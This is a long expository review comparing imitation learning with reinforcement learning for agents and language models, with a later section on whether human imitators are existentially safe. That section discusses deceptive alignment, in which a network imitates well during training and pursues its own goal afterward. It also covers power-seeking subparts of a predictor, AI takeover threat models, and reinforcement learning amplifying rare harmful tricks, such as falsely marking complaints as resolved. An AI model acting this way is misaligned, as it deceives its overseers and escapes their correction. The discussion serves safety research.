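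Agents can easily practice some computer tasks because a program can check the result, such as whether a file contains the right numbers. Other actions, such as sending an email or buying a ticket, affect people outside the experiment. Developers can have the agent practice these on copies of websites, or train it first on demonstrations so that it makes fewer haphazard attempts.

### Why imitation usually comes first

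Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and in a long task random actions almost never produce one. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and only one of ten possible actions is right at each step. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. An imitator that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in $0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$ of attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises its accuracy at each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time.

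In 2022, OpenAI trained an agent for the building game Minecraft on about 70,000 hours of online video, then had it practise with rewards. The agent made a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long chain of earlier steps, in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent that began with random actions and practised with the same rewards earned almost no reward.

AlphaGo Zero got useful results from its first game of Go, because even a game between two random players ends with a winner. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so it kept getting both wins and losses. But a robot that moves its arms at random beside an espresso machine won't make coffee and will learn very little. Developers can make early success more likely by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier tasks. In the game ASKA, the agent practised on tasks that Gemini predicted it could manage.

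Starting from imitation can also narrow what an agent tries. Amin and colleagues' robot finds new behaviour mainly through randomness in its policy and operators' corrections. This works when the imitated behaviour is already reasonable, but the robot would rarely discover a way of folding a shirt that was far from anything operators had used. AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, came to prefer corner sequences that were previously unknown. It also learned "ladders" very late, although human beginners learn these long chains of captures in their first lessons.

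It is hard to tell how much starting from human data limits an agent's final performance, even in Go. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0, so that start clearly did not hold it to human level. In a later match reported by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-designed inputs that Zero didn't, so we can't tell from the match how much of the difference came from the human games.

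## What reinforcement learning adds to language models trained by imitation

AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random moves, but a language model that wrote at random would almost never produce a correct answer, so developers start with a model that already imitates text. Researchers disagree about how much of the finished model's ability comes from imitation and how much comes from later training that rewards success. Most of the evidence concerns mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

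### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

This method needs only a set of problems and a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way of training large reasoning models after pre-training. It works like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, writing out its reasoning and putting its final answer in a fixed format.
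2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. Training compares the scores within the group, as it did for the K2 models, and updates the model to favour the better attempts. A cap limits how much one update can change, and a KL penalty usually keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

The comparison divides by the spread of the scores, which gives rare successes extra weight. If only one of 16 attempts is right, that attempt gets a value of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If half are right, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

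Unlike a majority vote among the model's answers, reinforcement learning can correct a mistake that the model makes more often than it gives the right answer, because training raises the probability of the right answer until it exceeds that of the mistake. But the grading program usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

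*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known test of this method. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The company suspected that human solutions would restrict what the model tried, partly because people tend to leave out the steps where they check their work. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and the right format. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

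On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it went back more often to check a step or try another approach.

Although R1-Zero skipped fine-tuning, it was still trained partly by imitation, because its base model had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also found that some web pages in this data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that the base model had therefore seen a lot of written reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then select from.

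R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
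| After fine-tuning on selected outputs and other data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After more reinforcement learning, partly on predicted preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training on a few thousand demonstrations raised the AIME score to 59.0%, a gain about 70% as large as the one R1-Zero made through millions of attempts. However, DeepSeek says it trained other models on reasoning that R1-Zero had discovered, so we can't tell from this result how far purely human demonstrations would have gone.

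No program can check whether an essay is good, so for such tasks DeepSeek trained other networks to predict which answers people would prefer. It used these networks' scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit their mistakes. Reinforcement learning still improved chat quality a lot, but DeepSeek could not safely run it for as long as in mathematics.

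### Giving the base model more attempts

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that R1-Zero learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these explanations using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

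Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second never. The average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt and far worse with 256, because it has lost the second problem altogether.

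To estimate pass@k more precisely, researchers make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ that are right. The estimate for the problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no right answer. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120 = 53\%$.

Yue and colleagues found that scores crossed in the same way in real models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 others.

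| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on problems outside the training set came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model improved mainly on the training problems, while the number of other problems it could solve in 256 attempts kept falling.

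On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems when given many attempts. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones.

Guessing could inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved seven of these, and of the six they could judge, five had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The sample is small, but the pattern was similar in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

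The claim that the base model sets an upper bound is still too strong. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the 821 other problems, and three of the trained models scored between 0.1 and 0.6 points above the base model at 256 attempts. These differences are too small to show that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but they don't show that the range shrank either. The experiments also used fairly small models, and the researchers suggest that more training, better exploration or feedback over several turns might change the result.

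In the same study, imitation did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A model fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts the two were given. But R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned model may have been copying solutions that R1 had found through trial and error.

### Longer training and new problems

NVIDIA's ProRL project tried much longer training. The company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 tasks, including mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles (*Scaling Up RL*, 2025). A KL penalty kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself, and whenever progress stalled, the researchers replaced that copy with a more recent one. Single-attempt scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The team argued that long training can extend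 a model's reasoning well beyond its starting point, especially where it started out weak.

Single-attempt scores can't test that claim. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL's released models with their starting model, question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model didn't, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved the remaining 793.

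Some questions would switch between solved and unsolved even if training had changed nothing, because a rare success may turn up in one set of attempts and not in another. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why there were 48 gains and 175 losses, though it may well explain some of the 48. Better evidence of new ability comes from three kinds of puzzle, including one version of a graph-colouring task, where the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown.

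On another graph-colouring task, the trained model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time and the starting model 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

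ProRL's starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so these results don't show what reinforcement learning adds to a model trained only on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues also compared training methods using one base model and one set of mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem on the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% and fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and reinforcement learning 55.2%. The two methods did not have the same information, because the fine-tuned model copied worked solutions while reinforcement learning used only the final answers.

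No number of failed attempts can show that a base model is unable to solve a problem, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. If it fails 256 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 8,192 failures, the upper limit is about 0.04%. A "new" solution is therefore one that the base model would not find within a chosen number of attempts.

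This matters most for long tasks, where small gains at each step multiply. A base model that gets each of a proof's 20 steps right half the time completes it about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Reinforcement learning on easier problems could make the steps reliable enough for the proof to succeed often, without teaching the model any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning extends ability this way, improving small steps until the model can combine them into reasoning that the base model did not produce. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

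Other work from 2026 tries to stop the losses or add new solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to training that commits the model to one approach on problems the base model solves only occasionally, so that the rare successful solutions disappear. The paper's remedy protects these solutions but doesn't add any the base model lacked.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a small amount of imitation to get a model past problems where reinforcement learning stalls because every attempt fails and there is no success to reinforce. They choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it can't solve in 256. They fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to these 20, then apply reinforcement learning to a wider set, and run the whole procedure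 three times. Across five starting models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score at 256 attempts by 0.5 points, while the combined method raised it by 9.8.

### Whether fine-tuning only memorises

Reinforcement learning may also help a model cope when a task changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test, the instructions gave them values of 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model trained with directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left".

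Both methods started from the same partly trained model with 11 billion parameters and used the same amount of computation.

| Task with changed rules | Starting model | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, from pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, from pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

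Every demonstration used compass directions, so a model could predict them all without using the instruction that specified which kind of directions to give. This probably explains the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, rather than a loss of the ability to navigate.

However, when Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the base model in the card game without fine-tuning it first, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a model that had been fine-tuned for too long.

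Later papers attribute poor generalisation more to the demonstrations than to imitation itself. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations did not include long written reasoning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which fine-tuning on written reasoning with varied instructions generalised better than reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning given enough data from a suitable source. Chu and colleagues' results therefore apply to narrow demonstrations and don't support a general rule that imitation leads to memorisation.

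The evidence on combining the methods is also mixed. According to the survey, some studies found that fine-tuning first made later reinforcement learning less effective, especially when the base model was already strong. But the survey also cites work showing that some reported advantages of other approaches over the usual sequence, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, came from bugs in the training software. Once the researchers fixed the bugs, the usual sequence did best.

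Some of the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning is mathematical. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites a proof that fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a particular reward. The reward is zero unless the model writes the demonstration $y^*$, in which case it is $1/\pi(y^*)$, where $\pi(y^*)$ is the model's probability of writing it. The reward is 1,000 for a demonstration the model would write once in 1,000 attempts, and 2 for one it would write half the time. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the model most strongly towards text it was unlikely to write. This can teach it something it would never have tried, but can also disturb what it already does well. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts, so it is less disruptive but can't reward a solution that never appears.

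### Imitating a model's own successes

A developer can combine the two methods by having a model attempt many problems, keeping the correct answers and fine-tuning the model on them. DeepSeek did this midway through R1's training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek selected the model's best outputs and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples.

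This stage uses the ordinary imitation loss, with the model itself as the demonstrator. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 20 times. A copy that perfectly imitates all 100 answers will also be right 20% of the time, and so, on average, will a copy that imitates 20 answers picked at random. A copy that imitates only the 20 right answers will be right every time on that question. The improvement comes from checking the answers and selecting the right ones.

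The same point holds for the simplest kind of reinforcement learning. If an attempt $y$ earns a reward $r(y)$, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\big]$$

Here $\nabla \ln \pi(y)$ is the update that behaviour cloning would make to copy $y$. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model copies its successes and ignores its failures. If every attempt earned 1, the updates would cancel out:

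$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

On average, a model learns nothing by imitating all its own attempts. The version of reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero makes successes more probable and failures less probable, so it gets more information from the same attempts than it would by keeping only the successes.

The reward may not explain the whole gain from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study suggesting that some models improve even with noisy or irrelevant rewards. If so, part of the gain may come from strengthening habits the base model already had. Researchers would need a control group with random rewards to measure that part.

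In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives another reason to prefer a model's own attempts, which is that its strengths differ from people's. He recommends imitation only until the model succeeds some of the time. A solution the model found itself is at least one it could carry out, whereas the block-stacking robot described earlier couldn't match the person's speed.

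### Mathematical results of 2026

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the best systems of 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

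In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

These results are strong evidence that current training methods combined can take a model beyond most human mathematicians on some problems. They don't settle whether imitation has a ceiling, because the systems weren't trained by imitation alone. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, so it was clearly part of their training. We can't tell from the final scores how much each stage contributed.

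OpenAI could learn more about what reinforcement learning added by giving the base model the same problems and many attempts at each, with Lean to check the proofs. If the base model solved most of the problems, reinforcement learning would mainly have made success more frequent. If it failed, we would learn only that it couldn't find the proofs in that many attempts. Even a success wouldn't show what a model can learn by imitating only people if its pre-training text included solutions by earlier models trained with reinforcement learning.

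## Whether an imitator of humans would be safe

A model rewarded for success may find methods that nobody showed it, and some of those methods may be harmful. For example, a program rewarded for reducing a company's number of unresolved complaints might learn to mark complaints as resolved without reading them. A program that imitates the company's most trusted clerk would do this only as often as the clerk does. Some researchers want imitators for this reason. A good copy does nothing its source would not do, so a developer who trusts the source doesn't have to foresee and forbid every harmful shortcut.

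### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the worst case, in which an AI system takes control of the world and humanity dies out. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate people will probably imitate them well.
2. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
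3. Very few people who did gain it would accept human extinction.
4. A learner that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, so an advanced imitator will probably not do this.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that training pushes the learner towards being indistinguishable from people. Cohen and Hutter say that anyone who expects this to end in catastrophe should justify every step in their account of how it would happen.

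The conclusion is narrow, because people commit fraud and break into computers, and a faithful imitator of people might too. The argument also applies only to models that imitate humans. The second and third premises don't cover what another AI would do, however well a model copies it. Much of the text in the K2 models' pre-training came from AI, so this gap affects even base models.

Three of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer are fairly speculative. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might explain its data as a broadcast by intelligent beings who plan to slip in harmful "mistakes" later. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same data has a simpler explanation without the broadcasters. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that takes itself to be in a story about an AI conquering the world and continues it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how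 to conquer the real world, so an imitation of the author wouldn't either. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to imitate people's planning must be able to plan and might use that ability for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody has shown why any part of the model would carry out a plan it computed only to predict a person.

The other three objections matter more for capable imitators.

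### Planning better than the people in the data

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because people plan, a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn some form of planning when it imitates their decisions, but probably not exactly the human form. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, and the learner might infer a planner with no such limit, which could seek power as a means to almost any goal. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the objection, a learner may settle on "achieve this in the best possible way" because that is often simpler to describe than "achieve this as a person would".

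Their main reply is that the data rule this out, because even people's most thorough work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing control of the world to make sure the paper is good.

Evidence from recorded actions can quickly outweigh a learner's initial preference for the simpler explanation. Suppose the perfect planner takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the human one, and each bit removed from a description doubles that explanation's initial probability. The learner then starts by favouring the perfect planner by about a million to one. Each recorded action that is twice as likely under the human description halves that ratio. After 20 such actions the two explanations are equally probable, and after 40 the human one leads by about a million to one.

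A learner might still conclude that people plan perfectly in a few special situations. Cohen and Hutter reply that a rule with such exceptions would be more complicated than one that treats people as human in every situation. They add that nobody could assemble a dataset of only perfectly planned actions, because people can't recognise such actions.

But recordings can't separate two explanations that agree about everything recorded. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a result that makes this a serious limit. Cohen and Hutter worked on both this theorem and the reassuring argument. For any description of how a person behaves, there is another that matches it exactly until some event that has never happened, then switches to pursuing a simple goal as well as possible. If the switch takes 20 bits to describe, an ideal learner that favours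 simple explanations must give the second description at least a millionth of the weight of the first, even after years of recordings.

A one-in-a-million possibility rarely matters if the imitator just samples from its predictions. It matters much more if later training can amplify it.

Krueger was unsure how serious his objection was. He conceded that mistakes in imitating people might be relatively harmless, and that developers might choose models that can't represent this kind of planning. In a later exchange with Cohen, he suggested that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning, leaving a dangerous period in between. During ordinary behaviour cloning nobody acts on the network's outputs, so this would matter mainly if developers stopped training too early or if the planner could survive the rest of training.

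### Goal-directed parts inside a predictor

Yudkowsky's 2008 objection applies even if the learner understands people correctly. Predicting a strong chess player's move may require choosing which lines of play to examine. A part of the predictor that makes such choices has the goal of predicting accurately. Since more resources help with most goals, that part might try to take control of the world's resources to predict better.

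Cohen and Hutter point out that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal. They also argue that any part of the imitator pursuing a goal would need a model of what its choices do. In the simplest model, those choices affect only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In a more complicated model, they also affect a physical computer on Earth, and through it the outside world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects before it finishes. Simplicity then favours the first model, and a part that uses it has no reason to attempt anything outside the calculation.

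Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a good predictor of people must know a great deal about the Earth, including its computers, this knowledge isn't enough. The part would also need to know how the world would change if it chose differently, and nothing in its experience shows this.

This reply works best for a learner trained on fixed recordings, where a prediction never changes what comes next. In DAgger or reinforcement learning, the learner's actions change the situations it sees later. A goal-directed part of the learner would have evidence for the more complicated model, and a reason to use it if its goal covered more than one prediction.

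In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth accepts Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a person can take more intelligence than behaving like one, but finds it unclear whether such a predictor would have long-term aims beyond prediction. He notes that if the input made the person's next action certain, predicting it would be no harder than producing it. He therefore proposes giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity, and using recordings from longer before each action as training goes on, so that the learner can't simply detect a choice already made.

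### Imitating only while in training

The third objection adapts a 2019 argument by Evan Hubinger and others about what they call deceptive alignment. Suppose part of a network develops its own long-term goal and learns that training will alter that part if the network predicts badly. That part could then make the network imitate people perfectly until training ends, and pursue its goal afterward. The training loss couldn't reveal this, because it would be as low as that of a network that only imitated people. Hubinger and his co-authors used examples from reinforcement learning and claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen.

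Cohen and Hutter doubt that the necessary beliefs would arise. Training keeps whatever improves the predictions, and a part of the model can help predict the next recorded action without representing itself as lasting beyond the current calculation.

They also doubt that the deceptive part would last. The network would need one part that predicts people and another that decides whether to output the prediction. During training the decision is always yes, which takes no intelligence. Because each update adjusts the network's parameters to improve its predictions, training should gradually repurpose the deciding part's parameters for prediction, and that part's ability to pursue a goal would decay.

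Cohen and Hutter say this second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and is weaker if the two parts share weights. It also depends on the network having room for improvement, because when the predictions are nearly as good as they can be, the average update is close to zero and there is little pressure to reuse those parameters. The argument from good imitation doesn't rule out deception either, since a deceptive network would imitate people well in every situation that anyone had tested.

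### How close the copy has to be

The other replies assume that the imitation is close, but the training loss is a poor guide to whether it is close enough. Suppose a person never takes some harmful action, while the model has a 0.1% chance of taking it at each step and otherwise matches the person exactly. The model's loss is $-\ln 0.999 = 0.001$ above the minimum, which would be hard to notice. Over 1,000 steps, the model takes the action at least once in $1 - 0.999^{1000} = 63\%$ of runs.

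Random slips of this kind are unlikely to add up to a takeover, which would require many coordinated steps. If a plan needed ten such actions and the slips were independent, the probability of all ten occurring would be one in $10^{30}$. Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore robust to random errors. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a learner with a slightly wrong idea of what people want would make mistakes that all push in the same direction. A learner that lacks the person's abilities might also copy only the harmful part of the behaviour, like the robot in *Against mimicry* that could only knock over the blocks.

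Recent experiments suggest that imitators have more trouble carrying careful behaviour over to new tasks than careless behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares learners that imitate a safe teacher with learners that imitate a teacher who does the same tasks but ignores safety. The experiments cover a mathematical control problem, a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handles customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but learners had considerably more trouble generalising from the safe teacher to new tasks. An imitator may therefore remain competent in unfamiliar situations but stop being cautious.

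One remedy is for the imitator to ask the demonstrator what to do when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator.

| | First model | Second model | Imitator |
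|---|---|---|---|
| Give a refund | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Refuse | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Threaten the customer | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask the clerk | – | – | 20% |

The imitator never makes a threat on its own, because under one plausible model the clerk wouldn't make one. The paper proves that an event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge has a limited probability with the imitator in charge, and that the imitator asks for help less and less often. In a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients, the imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent it was copying. Over 20 runs, it asked for help with an average of 487 of roughly 12,300 requests, and no client left.

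The proof requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the models the learner considers, and nobody can run the general method exactly at the scale of a language model. The method also still needs people to answer the learner's questions. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) notes that in fully general environments, no agent can guarantee safety without some outside guidance.

### Whether people are safe to copy

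Even a perfect copy of a person is only as safe as that person would be in its place. Cohen and Hutter's second premise is that nobody has ever taken total control, but that may be true only because nobody could. Matthew Barnett made this objection in a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of their paper. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but his reason was that he expected them to lack the power to take total control, which he considered a poor guarantee in the long run.

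Vasco Grilo replied that few people would seek so much power. He argued that someone given $10 million would have little desire to take risks to reach $10 trillion. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people would want $10 trillion without others' broad consent, if they could get it and spend it. Both were fairly confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want human extinction. The third premise is therefore better supported than the second. But it rules out only extinction, and a copy with human motives and enormous power might still become a tyrant.

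In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people do want human extinction or mass death. Grilo answered that such people won't be the ones training the most powerful models. But a model trained on text from the whole internet has already learned from their writing. If one writer in 10,000 held such views and the model imitated a random writer in each of a million conversations, about 100 conversations would reflect them. Sampling at a low temperature would favor more common views, but a user could bring the rare ones back by giving the model text in these writers' style to continue.

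A copy would also be in a position no person has ever been in. It might run much faster than a human brain, exist in thousands of instances and know that it was a copy. Wyeth accepts that running a copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it could drive it insane. People who discussed his proposal raised concerns about manipulative leaders, the corrupting effect of power, and values that change over the years. Wyeth would copy more than ten people, eventually perhaps everyone, and rely on them to band together against any who turned out to be dangerous. His safeguard is therefore a balance of power as well as good character. A thousand copies of one person wouldn't provide that balance, since they would all have the same weaknesses.

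### What happens to the claim as ability grows

An imitator that can do only what people can do is of limited use. Every way of making it more capable than the people it imitates weakens the claim that it does only what a human would do, though some do so much more than others.

An imitator run at a low temperature keeps most of the safety of imitating humans, because it takes the most common human action in each situation. This removes rare harmful actions and blunders, but it can also remove rare scruples. Suppose 60% of accountants would approve a doubtful set of accounts and 40% would refuse. The imitator would refuse 40% of the time at temperature one, and never near temperature zero. This argument also applies better to single actions than to whole plans, since a series of common actions can combine into a plan that no single person would have followed.

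An imitator that combines what different people know could do things that no one of them could, even if it still did only what some human would want to do. A chemist and an engineer may each know half of how to make something dangerous, and an imitator of both might know all of it. This makes the second premise less reassuring, along with the reply to Branwen that human authors don't know how to conquer the world.

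Reinforcement learning after imitation breaks the claim, because it rewards actions for their results, whether or not a person would take them. Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to an imitator. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

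Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the imitator's probability of output $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An output stays impossible if the imitator gives it a probability of exactly zero, but a learned predictor hardly ever does that. Suppose the imitator gives a harmful trick a probability of one in a million, and the trick earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0.

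| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Factor favouring the trick | Probability of the trick after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Later training can amplify the one-in-a-million possibilities that a cautious learner can't rule out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that once something unprecedented and simple to describe has happened, an agent can pursue its reward almost perfectly while adding little KL divergence, even if the people in the data would never behave that way. If the switch to this behavior takes 20 bits to describe, the total KL divergence over the agent's lifetime is at most $20 \ln 2 \approx 14$. More recordings hardly help, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

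The proof concerns ideal learners. To see whether it applies to real ones, the researchers used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Mixtral-8x7B, an openly released language model. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the ordinary imitator in the penalty with one that asks when unsure. In theory this would avoid the problem, but they couldn't test it because the method is too demanding to run.

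Updating the reference copy during training, as NVIDIA's ProRL project did, loosens the constraint further. The penalty then limits how far the model moves between these updates, but not how far it ends up from the original imitator. Cohen and Hutter don't claim that their argument covers such systems. They think advanced agents that plan over the long term to maximise a reward are a real danger, and suggest that regulators treat imitators separately.

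Byrnes objects to Wyeth's plan on similar grounds, since the safety argument wouldn't cover any other kind of learning added after imitation. His example is an agent that learns *Pac-Man* from players who are always nice to the ghosts. If the agent then trains to raise its score, it will soon stop being nice to them.

Wyeth replies that the system could also learn its way of learning by imitation. The argument would then still apply, because the system would change only as a person might. But people's values change too, and Wyeth suspects that a copy would gradually drift from the original. He also says that imitation with very large neural networks isn't safe by default, and advises against starting from an existing large model, so his safer imitator would lack most of what current models know. He expects it to fall behind systems that combine huge models with reinforcement learning, by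 more than a constant factor. The plan would therefore be much easier to carry out if the more dangerous kinds of AI research were paused.

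## Imitation-trained agents as alignment research assistants

An imitator that falls behind other AI systems might still be good enough to do research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Few people do this research well. A copy of one of them could be useful without being a better researcher than the person, because it could work faster and run on many computers at once.

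### How the idea developed

The first proposals to make AI safer by having it imitate people were meant for uses other than alignment research. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed "robust human imitation" among eight research problems. They thought it close to impossible to specify by hand a goal that a very capable system could safely pursue. Instead, the system could aim to do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk on the same research, describes the appeal of a system that might use a machine's advantages while mostly keeping to ordinary human strategies.

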